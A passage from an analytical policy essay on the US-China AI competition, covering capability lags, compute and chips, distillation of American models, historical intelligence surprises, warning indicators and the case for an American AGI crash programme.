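| British institute, narrow cyber tasks, two Chinese models | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, Epoch's index, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

Percentage gaps are less useful. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gave Stanford University's figure of 2.7 percent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent in October. According to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), the Stanford figure compares ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. A 39-point lead on that scale means that people prefer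 the American model about 56 percent of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6 percent without any change in the models.

Estimates of the gap in months can also understate the American lead, because Epoch dates models by their public release and American laboratories often keep their best models to themselves for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead for this reason.

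A planner also needs to forecast how soon China will match today's best American model. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected users in April 2026, and scaling01 expects Chinese models to equal it around March 2027, a gap of 11 months. Ahmed (2026) warned in November that the Chinese lag could reach nine months, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### Compute, money, power and people

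American dominance in compute is much clearer. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that, as of March 2025, about 75 percent of the capacity in their sample was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. The newer sixteen-to-one figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, via ChinaTalk. It compares the compute that leading laboratories can use, including what Chinese laboratories rent abroad, so the two ratios measure different things.

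The gap in chip production is even wider. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned about the risks of advanced AI, said in late 2026 that American companies produced about 50 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, though Taiwanese factories make most of the American chips. Export controls prevent Chinese factories from buying the most advanced chip-making machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The factories are also short of the very fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours said that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, put Chinese memory in only about 16 percent of its 2026 AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling and slower substitutes for the rest.

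Chips must also exchange data quickly, because a large training run divides its calculations among thousands of chips, which sit idle while they wait for data. Huawei has built its own network to link its chips, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts the network's speed at less than half that of Nvidia's.

American companies also have more money to spend on AI than Chinese ones. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. American private investment in AI in 2025 was 23 times the Chinese figure, although that comparison leaves out much of China's state funding. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according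 to 80,000 Hours.

China has the advantage in electricity. It used more than 10 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, over twice as much as the United States. A data centre drawing one gigawatt all year would use less than 0.1 percent of that.

China comes closest to the United States in research talent. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and more of them now stay to work there. An older count by the think tank MacroPolo found that 28 percent of leading researchers worked in China in 2022, up from 11 percent in 2019, while 42 percent worked in the United States. Salaries for junior researchers are still about twice as high at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for lower prices in China, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

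### Why the models are closer than the chips

A lead in months grows much more slowly than a lead in chips because each doubling of compute yields roughly the same improvement. The Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months per doubling. The actual lead is only about half of those 13 months, and analysts have offered several reasons for the difference.

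Chinese engineers have become good at saving compute. Chan told Congress about a DeepSeek design, since adopted by Z.ai and other Chinese laboratories, that reduces the computation a model needs to relate each piece of text to the others. The savings are modest. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of CAISI's seven cost tests and more expensive on the other two. Epoch doubts that scarcity makes Chinese laboratories more inventive than American ones, which can run many more experiments. Chinese laboratories also publish many of their methods, and a technique that both sides use does not change the ratio between them.

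Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A Chinese laboratory can ask an American model millions of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers. It can also use the American model to clean training data or grade its own model's attempts. The evidence that Chinese laboratories do this is strong. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

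The benefit of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is hard to estimate. When researchers trained smaller models on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, one with 32 billion parameters scored 94 percent on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 84 percent in mathematics but only 34 percent on difficult science questions, where R1 scored 72. Distillation seems to transfer narrow skills more easily than broad knowledge. The Institute for Progress estimates that it narrows China's lag by about six and a half months, as much as quadrupling China's compute would.

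That figure accounts for nearly the whole difference between the expected and actual leads, which makes it suspect, because it leaves almost nothing for efficiency or copied ideas to explain. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that distillation is useful at the start of training but far from the main source of Chinese progress. CNAS concedes that nobody outside the companies can run the decisive experiment of training the same Chinese model with and without American outputs.

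On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA called distillation a core part of several Chinese companies' strategy, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They said the companies had been extracting capabilities since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, and had narrowed the gap while cutting their costs.

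China's commerce ministry replied the next day. National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry called the accusation baseless, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American developers had disclosed using it on Chinese models. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The reply is more a defence of distillation than a denial, and it fits the evidence from Anthropic. But the American agencies have much better evidence that the companies distilled than that distillation closed the gap.

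American companies have since made distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the Institute for Progress is right and the defences hold, the Chinese lag should grow well beyond seven months, but if Beren is right, it should barely change.

Foreign chips are the remaining explanation. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. In 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just under the export limits. Others smuggle chips, but most of the foreign supply is rented. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented servers and bring it home.

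### What Beijing could change within a year

These figures reflect China without a crash programme, or at least without a public one. To judge what it could do, a planner has to ask what would change if Xi ordered one.

Pooling compute would probably have the largest quick effect. Chinese compute is spread among several large companies and a handful of start-ups, and much of it serves customers. Suppose the strongest laboratory controls a fifth of it and Beijing raises that share to three-fifths. The laboratory's compute would triple, and by the arithmetic above it would gain about five months, which is most of the present gap. The real gain would be smaller and slower. The pool would mix Nvidia chips, gaming cards and Huawei chips in scattered data centres, and foreign governments could shut off the part in Malaysia or Norway. The laboratory would also need months for experiments and training,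 while American laboratories kept improving.

Matching the American companies' investment would take about $660 billion more a year, roughly 3 percent of China's economic output, which a determined government could afford for a while. China would also have enough electricity, but its laboratories would still need to find enough chips to buy.

China could buy some advanced chips immediately. Washington approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, in January 2026, but Beijing told its companies to hold off on buying it, to protect Chinese chipmakers. Xi could reverse that instruction in a day, though the sales would remain legal only as long as Washington allowed them.

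The government could also reassign researchers. Remler argues in *Red Lines* (2026) that Chinese companies cannot legally or politically refuse a request from the Party, though he admits that practical obstacles slow the military's use of civilian technology. But putting the best researchers into one national laboratory could hurt China's AI development. Gul, in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026), attributes China's strength to its dozens of capable developers. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, credits open sharing with speeding up their work. A secret crash programme would have to give up much of that sharing.

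Chip manufacturing is the constraint Beijing could not remove within a year. New factories take years to build and bring up to speed, China cannot buy the best chipmaking machines, and Chinese companies cannot yet make enough memory for the AI chips they already design. Even if China doubled its output of AI chips and American companies did not expand theirs, American companies would still make about 25 times as many.

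### Following and leading

One objection is that a fast follower's strength is little evidence that it could lead. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding close behind another, who keeps up with less effort because there is less wind. The laboratories see which methods work, buy training data after its price has fallen, and learn from American models. ChinaTalk estimates that without an American frontier to follow, they would be 13 or 14 months behind. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, went further in September, saying that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us".

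The reply is mostly right, but Bessent's "never" is too strong. Epoch points out that a laboratory can pass the leader only through its own innovations, but that catching up with few resources makes it easier to leap ahead later. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* finds that with each new generation, open models have taken half as long as before to match the first closed model. The trend could reverse, because American laboratories can run more copies of better models to speed up their own research.

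A country can be dangerous in AI even if it never takes the lead. The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, so it could probably compromise a small, poorly defended company network if someone gave it a way in. Remler therefore wants officials to ask what Chinese systems can do, not just how far behind they are.

A planner who looked only at capability would conclude that China can match almost any American model within about a year, whether or not Beijing orders a race, and she would start preparing defences now. If she also assumed the worst about Beijing's intentions, she would expect a pooled Chinese programme to come close to the frontier and perhaps draw level for a time. She would not expect it to build a long lead before Chinese factories could supply far more chips, so she would watch their output, especially of memory, more closely than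 the latest Chinese model's scores. She would also revise her estimate whenever Washington changed the rules on selling or renting chips, or American companies changed who could use their models, even if nothing had changed in China.

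## Could a Chinese AI breakthrough come as a surprise?

The forecast that China will stay about half a year behind relies on models that outsiders can test and chips that they can count. It would be wrong if a Chinese laboratory had made a breakthrough that outsiders had missed, or had noticed and dismissed. Much of the research on surprise attacks suggests that dismissal is the greater risk.

### Signals, noise and dismissed warnings

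Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) is the classic study of how Japan surprised the United States in December 1941. She concluded that American officials had never had so complete a picture of an enemy. She argued that they were surprised because signals, the evidence that pointed to the coming attack, were buried in noise, the evidence that pointed elsewhere. Much of the noise suggested a Japanese move southward or into Siberia. Some signals moved slowly through the bureaucracy, secrecy rules kept others from people who could have used them, and nobody at the centre combined the evidence. In the foreword, Thomas Schelling blamed "a poverty of expectations", meaning a habit of watching for familiar dangers rather than likely ones.

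Sometimes the lack of a signal was evidence. The Japanese carriers stopped using their radios before the attack on Pearl Harbor. American naval analysts guessed the carriers were in home waters, as they had been during earlier silences. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, modelled the weeks before the attack and found that the silence carried considerable information, which the analysts misread.

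In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) thought that most major intelligence failures happened after the evidence had been found. Leaders often heard correct estimates and dismissed them, so he doubted that reorganising the agencies would help much. He also counted worst-case analysis among the popular remedies that either don't work or create new problems. One of his footnotes repeats a joke about a British Foreign Office man who denied every prediction of war between 1903 and 1950 and was "only wrong twice", which shows that a forecaster can have an excellent record on rare events by always predicting they won't happen.

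Michael Handel, a scholar of strategy and intelligence, argued that strong states are especially likely to dismiss warnings. The weaker side is drawn to surprise because it cannot win an open contest, while the stronger side judges a plan by how it would fare against an alert defender. The stronger side is therefore less likely to believe in a bold plan, which makes the plan safer to try. Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, applies this to the Hamas attack of 2023. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the plan at least a year earlier, but officers thought it was beyond Hamas's ability. China is the weaker side in compute because it has so few advanced chips, so an American official could easily dismiss evidence of a Chinese attempt at AGI as unrealistic.

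Handel's examples of technological surprise also include the German 88 mm anti-aircraft gun, an example cited in the blog post *Desired organizational characteristics* (2021). The Germans used the gun against British tanks in 1941, and the British did not realize this for several months. Kim's *Modern Technology and Military Technological Surprise* lists new uses of existing weapons as a source of such surprises, along with laboratory breakthroughs and the rapid fielding of known technology. The Soviet bomb, Sputnik and DeepSeek's R1 were all closest to rapid fielding, because experts already knew each was possible.

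### The Soviet bomb, 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had repeated its forecast that the earliest possible date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. It repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before President Truman announced it (Burr 2009).

The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency's forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb was off by only "a few months". That was roughly right counting from mid-1950, but he had called that date only "remotely possible" in a 1948 memorandum to Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. Counting from the date he thought most likely, the error was nearly four years. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) puts it at five years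 or more, which is too high.

American forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb got worse as evidence accumulated. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), analysts with very little evidence guessed in October 1946 that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Over the next two years, they moved their estimate towards 1953. They were confident that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore and that Western export controls were keeping useful equipment out. They also based their timetable on the American project, although the Soviets had spies inside it and knew that a bomb would work.

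The best contrary evidence came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In January 1947 an informant reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. Pure calcium can separate uranium metal from its ore, and nobody had a non-nuclear use for that much of it. Shipping papers showed some of it going to a Soviet uranium plant. The CIA's analysts recognised that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but decided that the Soviets did not have enough ore to supply them.

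They had trusted an old estimate of what the Soviets had over new evidence of what the Soviets were using. An analyst in 2026 could make the same mistake by rejecting a credible report of an enormous Chinese training run because export controls should have left China without the chips.

### Sputnik, 1957

In 1955 both superpowers announced that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. Sputnik reached orbit on 4 October 1957. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) shows that the Eisenhower administration knew of the Soviet plans and expected a satellite by the end of 1957. It concludes that for officials there was "no surprise and no intelligence failure". Ryan and Keeley worked for the CIA and were writing in its journal, but the public announcement supports their conclusion.

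The American public and press were shocked anyway because, according to Langan Riekhof and Lin, a seemingly backward country had launched a satellite first. The government responded with new institutions, including the research agency that became DARPA. Langan Riekhof and Lin define a strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions, changes a strategic field and requires a major response. They admit that policymakers partly decide what qualifies by how they react. By that definition, a government can be strategically surprised by something its own analysts predicted. Eisenhower knew roughly when the satellite would launch but was much less prepared for the reaction at home. A president who knew the month in which a Chinese laboratory would match the best American model could also be unprepared for the reaction in Congress.

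### DeepSeek's R1, 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model works through a problem in many written steps before answering. It came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and anyone could download it. A week later Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent in a day, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion.

Specialists had expected most of this. In September 2024 OpenAI had shown what such reasoning models could do, and in November DeepSeek had released a preview of its own. In December DeepSeek published V3, the model it built R1 on, with a technical report that put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. Investors noticed that figure a month late, and many took it for the whole cost of the model, though DeepSeek had stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Nvidia's shares had recovered by the summer.

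Langan Riekhof and Lin think that policymakers missed the signs because they seldom talked to the researchers who followed Chinese work. They also describe a failure of imagination, similar to the earlier reasoning about uranium ore. Officials had assumed that advanced AI needed the most advanced chips, and did not consider that engineers who lacked enough of them might redesign their software to get more out of the chips they had.

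JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) concluded that DeepSeek had revealed how much of the competition was "happening out of view". But DeepSeek had been publishing its methods in English, so officials could have followed its work. A better excuse for their surprise is that experts were also sceptical. The experts consulted for RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) agreed that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI. They could still argue that DeepSeek's R1 model did not prove them wrong, because it followed OpenAI's method.

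The same paper included a scenario called "Chinese Surprise", in which Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announce a breakthrough after receiving huge amounts of government money. An official preparing for this scenario would have been watching three large, well-connected organisations, but R1 came from a start-up funded by a hedge fund.

### How a larger surprise could arise

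R1 brought China nearer to the frontier, but a planner who fears AGI worries more about a laboratory that passes the frontier before outsiders know. A laboratory could do this by keeping a model secret, finding a different technical route, using AI to speed up its own research, or stealing an American model. Some of these would be much easier than others to detect from the compute they require.

A secret model trained by today's methods would be the easiest to detect. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, including servers and cooling, about as much as 100,000 American homes. The builders need substations and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph, and suppliers, who tend to talk about their orders. Outsiders would probably learn that the cluster existed, but they would have much more trouble learning that it was training a secret model, because a cluster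 that serves customers looks the same from above. The laboratory could also hide the work by dividing it among several smaller sites, though this would slow training somewhat.

A new method could escape notice completely. Suppose a Chinese laboratory found a way to train equally good models with a quarter of the compute. At a little over three months of progress per doubling, this would equal about six and a half months of progress, nearly all of the present gap, with no extra chip orders or power lines for outsiders to see. An approach based on robots and factories, such as the one researchers are trying in Wuhan, would also be hard to spot because the work would be spread among ordinary businesses.

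But a better method is hard to keep secret for long. Engineers change jobs, and American laboratories could apply the same method with about sixteen times as much compute. Wirtz similarly argues that in war, the stronger side's advantages return once the surprise has faded. This will not reassure people who believe that even a few months' lead in AGI would be decisive.

AI that speeds up its own development might give the least warning. Some Chinese researchers openly want this, and the road map for self-improving AI that CNA reported in September 2026 is titled "The Last AI Built by Humans". Observers could detect such an effort from its compute use only if the system needed large experiments to test its ideas. In that case the laboratory would use more and more chips, and a Chinese laboratory would run short before an American one. If most of the gains came from better code and small experiments,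 observers could learn very little from the chip count. Researchers disagree about which is more likely.

Stealing a model would leave the smallest trace in China. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The thief skips the training run, the step that most needs a giant cluster, and can run one copy in a modest server room. Only running very many copies or training the model further would take a great deal of compute. Burr reports that spying on the American atomic bomb project saved the Soviets a year or two. Watching the networks of American laboratories would probably be a better way to detect a theft of weights than watching Chinese data centres. Theft would at first let China only match the model it stole.

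### What to watch

Monitoring is a hedge against these possibilities. It costs less than a crash programme and limits the loss if the assumption that China is not racing turns out to be false, but it only works if the warning comes early enough. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, an analyst repeatedly decides whether to raise an alert or wait for more evidence, weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a warning that leaves too little time to respond. The model assumes that the analyst and the leader she advises agree about how bad each mistake would be. According to Betts, however, warnings tend to fail because leaders are unwilling to accept them.

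CNAS wants Washington to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the best models. It also warns that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment, which is a good reason to watch the inputs as well as test scores. JPMorganChase recommends following slow-moving indicators such as grid capacity, which can change years before the models do. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest continuously scanning scientific papers, patents and commercial activity, and having scientists try to build what a rival might build under the rival's constraints. For example, an American team restricted to the chips that Chinese companies could buy in 2024 might have given officials better warning of R1 than satellites could.

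| Indicator | What it can show | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Roughly how large a training run could be, and whether one buyer is stockpiling | It misses many smuggled and rented chips, and does not show what the chips are for |
| Power demand | Where large data centres are, and when they start work | Ordinary cloud services use power too, and several small sites attract little attention |
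| Pooled compute | That officials rank one laboratory above paying customers | Officials may pool chips simply to use idle ones, and could hide a transfer between companies |
| Researchers who stop publishing | That their work has become valuable or secret | Companies also stop publishing to protect profits, and people change jobs |
| Official language | A change in what the leadership wants lower officials to do | Leaders can order a secret programme without changing a word in public |

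Pooled compute is probably the best of these signals for judging intentions, because chips are scarce in China. Chip purchases and power demand are better for judging capability, but they would have been nearly useless for predicting R1.

When researchers suddenly stop publishing, it can be a sign that their work has become secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. The silence was informative because physicists had been publishing eagerly until then. A few years later, CIA analysts hoped to follow Soviet nuclear research through published papers, but by March 1948 the agency's field reports were claiming that no useful scientific information of any kind was coming out of the country. Soviet silence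 was much less useful as a clue because it was so general that no one group's silence stood out. Chinese AI laboratories still publish a lot, so a well-known team that suddenly stopped would attract attention, though it might only be following American companies, which published less as the competition grew.

### False alarms

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a Chinese laboratory is secretly close to a breakthrough. This is lower than the 40 percent chance used earlier that China is quietly racing, because a government can race for years without getting close. She then gets a warning from an indicator that goes off in 80 percent of cases when a laboratory is close and in 10 percent of cases when none is.

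Imagine 1,000 such situations. A breakthrough is close in 50 of them, and the indicator goes off in 40 of those. It also goes off in 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 alarms are real, so the chance that this one is real is about 30 percent. Many people would guess 80 percent because they forget how rarely a breakthrough is close. The alarm is still useful, since it raises the chance sixfold. If the indicator had not gone off, the chance would have dropped to about 1 percent.

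More indicators help if their mistakes are independent. The table assumes that each of them is as good as the one above.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real cases caught | False alarms in other cases | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator goes off | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Either of two goes off | 96% | 19% | 21% |
| Both of two go off | 64% | 1% | 77% |
| At least two of three go off | 90% | 3% | 63% |
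| All three of three go off | 51% | 0.1% | 96% |

An analyst with two indicators has to choose between missing more real cases and accepting more false alarms than she would with one. With three, she can raise the alarm when any two go off, which catches more real cases than a single indicator and produces less than a third as many false alarms.

Chip purchases and power demand are not independent indicators, however, because a company that builds a large data centre for office software will set off both. If the power indicator also goes off in half of the chip indicator's false alarms, two alarms together mean only a 40 percent chance of a real breakthrough, compared with 77 percent if the indicators were independent. It is better to combine indicators that go wrong for different reasons, such as chip purchases, publishing habits and the pooling of compute. They should also be hard for Beijing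 to manipulate all at once.

Nobody knows the real error rates. Analysts could estimate an indicator's false alarm rate by checking it against past commercial projects in China, but they cannot measure how often it detects a secret approach to AGI, because as far as anyone knows there has never been one. The 80 percent detection rate is therefore a guess, and probably an optimistic one if the Chinese government is trying to hide the work.

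Officials who wait for all three indicators in the table to agree can be almost certain that the alarm is real, but they will miss about half of the real cases. This supports Copple (2024), who argues in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that intelligence analysts' traditional division of warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous ones gives policymakers a false sense of security.

Acting on every alarm has drawbacks too. If an analyst checks an indicator once a year and it has a 10 percent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm within ten years is 65 percent. After an expensive false alarm, people may ignore the next warning, as David Elazar found in Israel in 1973. The obvious answer is to respond to weak warnings with small, inexpensive steps. The best example is how the United States discovered the Soviet bomb.

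In 1949 the Air Force was flying aircraft with special filters over the North Pacific to pick up radioactive dust. On 3 September a plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back traces that triggered alert number 112. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111, so by that record alone the chance that this one was a bomb was below 1 percent. The Air Force sent more planes to collect air samples. A private laboratory and the scientists at Los Alamos analysed the dust separately, the Navy found debris in rainwater, and the British sent up their own flights. Within three weeks the government was sure enough for Truman to announce the Soviet test. The CIA's analysts had been certain about the uranium ore and were wrong. The Air Force checked the new alert despite 111 false alarms because a few extra flights cost very little.

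## Should the United States assume the worst about China's AI plans?

Some American advisers would prefer not to wait for a warning about China's progress. In February 2025, a week after DeepSeek's R1 sent Nvidia's shares tumbling, Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time. He did not want to rely on the intelligence agencies to announce "suddenly, one day" that China was further ahead than they had thought.

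Kuiken was defending the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. He and the other eleven commissioners had asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defence would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which requires suppliers to fill those orders first. The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, then added that it would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". The second description is closer to superintelligence, so Congress would have had trouble telling when the programme had succeeded.

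### Which worst case?

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) use "the worst" to mean crises that AI could force on a president this decade, perhaps within the current term, rather than the worst China might be planning. These include job losses and a pandemic engineered with AI's help. They cite as precedents the attacks of September 11, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when officials could see the underlying trends but had not planned for the hardest forms they might take. They say that leading American and Chinese companies are racing to AGI, but a government that took their advice would prepare for an engineered pandemic whether it started with a Chinese programme, a terrorist or an accident in California.

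RAND, where Predd works, runs exercises of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which a simulated national security adviser leads participants through a crisis. Girven counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios and says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction. This kind of worst-case planning is cheap because officials rehearse a bad event without spending as if it were certain. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, call for a more resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled weapons, but say that theirs is not a strategy for winning the race. So someone can assume the worst about AI and still reject the commission's programme.

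### Why a small lead might be decisive

The first argument for the programme is that Washington might get little warning. Satellites can't photograph a better training method, and Xi could order a crash programme in a day. The commissioners also thought it had become unlikely that anyone could dissuade him from actions that risked a catastrophic conflict. If they are right, outsiders might see no debate in Beijing before the policy changed.

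According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American policy circles came to believe after the release of ChatGPT that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. On that view, coming second would do the United States lasting harm, which makes the risk of misjudging China's plans harder to tolerate.

The belief in a sudden arrival matters most, because it can turn a lead of a few months into a very large advantage. Suppose an AI system that improves itself takes six months to double its research ability, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A rival follows the same path three months later. After six months, the leader is less than twice as good as the rival. After eleven and a quarter months, the leader has doubled four times and the rival has not finished its second doubling,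 so the leader is more than four times as good, although the gap is still three months. If every doubling took six months, the leader would never be more than about 1.4 times as good.

Nobody knows which of these patterns AI research will follow. Doublings cannot keep getting shorter forever, since experiments need chips and time. The leader would also have to do something useful with its lead. CNAS notes that AGI would bring power only if it could do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this could prove unworkable. According to *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, the American military can take more than a year to certify a model. If it took that long and the American lead were about seven months, China would have an equally good model before the Pentagon approved the American one. The Pentagon would presumably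 approve models faster in an emergency, but only if it recognized the emergency.

Kuiken also said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. Most Americans would agree. That is a reason to want the United States to stay ahead, but a sprint is only one way to do that.

### Thin evidence and interested parties

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, said when the report came out that China was racing towards AGI. But the 793-page report mentions AGI only a few times, always in passages recommending the American programme. Critics also found basic mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. The commissioners did describe a Chinese industrial policy of heavy subsidies meant to make the country self-sufficient and dominant in chips, batteries, robots and AI.

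The commissioners received classified briefings and could put material in a classified annex, so they may have had better evidence than outsiders can see. But Kuiken's advice not to wait for the intelligence agencies suggests that his own case did not depend on such evidence. Someone who plans against capabilities can argue from the possibility that China *could* race, without evidence that it will, but he then has to show that an American sprint is the best response to that possibility.

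American companies had been invoking a race with China for years. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an AGI Manhattan Project and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

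A claim can be true even if a company profits from it, and others profit from the opposite claim. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, says that America wins by sharing its technology. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, works to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, as the article discloses. Altman's statement is the most damaging example because he made a specific factual claim, and nobody has produced evidence of the project he described.

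### How a sprint could start a race

A more serious objection is that an American sprint could cause the Chinese sprint it is meant to beat, which is the security dilemma again. The earlier calculation, which set the loss from preparing at 1 and the loss from being caught unprepared at 50, left this out. Suppose China has a 10 percent chance of racing if the United States holds back and a 60 percent chance if the United States sprints. Suppose also that a race between the two governments causes the United States a loss of 10 through accidents, crises and waste, even when it is prepared.

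| Assumption | Expected loss if the US holds back | Expected loss if it sprints |
|---|---|---|
| A sprint raises the chance of a Chinese race from 10% to 60% | 5 | 7 |
| The same, but a two-sided race costs only 5 | 5 | 4 |
| China has a 60% chance of racing whatever the US does | 30 | 7 |

The numbers are invented, but they show what each side needs to prove. Opponents of a sprint need to show that it would change China's decision and that a two-sided race would be quite harmful. Supporters have a much stronger case if China's decision doesn't depend on American conduct, so they too need a view of Chinese intentions.

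Some evidence suggests that American rhetoric affects the debate about AI inside China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins with the claim that the United States is racing for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant told her this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

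One conversation is weak evidence, and the larger record suggests otherwise. Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, yet Transformer finds no concerted move by Beijing to centralise compute, which a state-led race would require. American pressure has so far led China to pursue self-sufficiency in chips. Beijing may be harder to provoke than the objection assumes. Another possible explanation is that private companies have done most of the American racing, and that a government programme named after the atomic bomb project would alarm Chinese leaders far more.

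The original Manhattan Project gives the commission's case little support. It was a race against Germany, which never built a bomb, and it helped to start the Soviet programme. Spies reported on the American work, and the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that scientists abroad had stopped publishing on fission. Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb after Hiroshima anyway, but he began earlier because the Americans had already started. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) adds that the American monopoly lasted only four years and that the arms race afterwards brought the country closer to destruction than ever.

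Rushing could also make accidents more likely. A 2019 article in Foreign Affairs argued that believing in a race was more dangerous than falling behind, because the belief would lead every country to deploy unsafe systems. A 2023 article in the magazine noted that Beijing's impatience for progress had invited disaster before. An accident in a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans too, so anyone who thinks China is careless has a reason not to push it to move faster.

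### "China will not stop"

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several American laboratories called for slower AI development, and the main objection was that China would not stop. That objection is a prediction about China's intentions, and it often comes from people who say that nobody can know those intentions.

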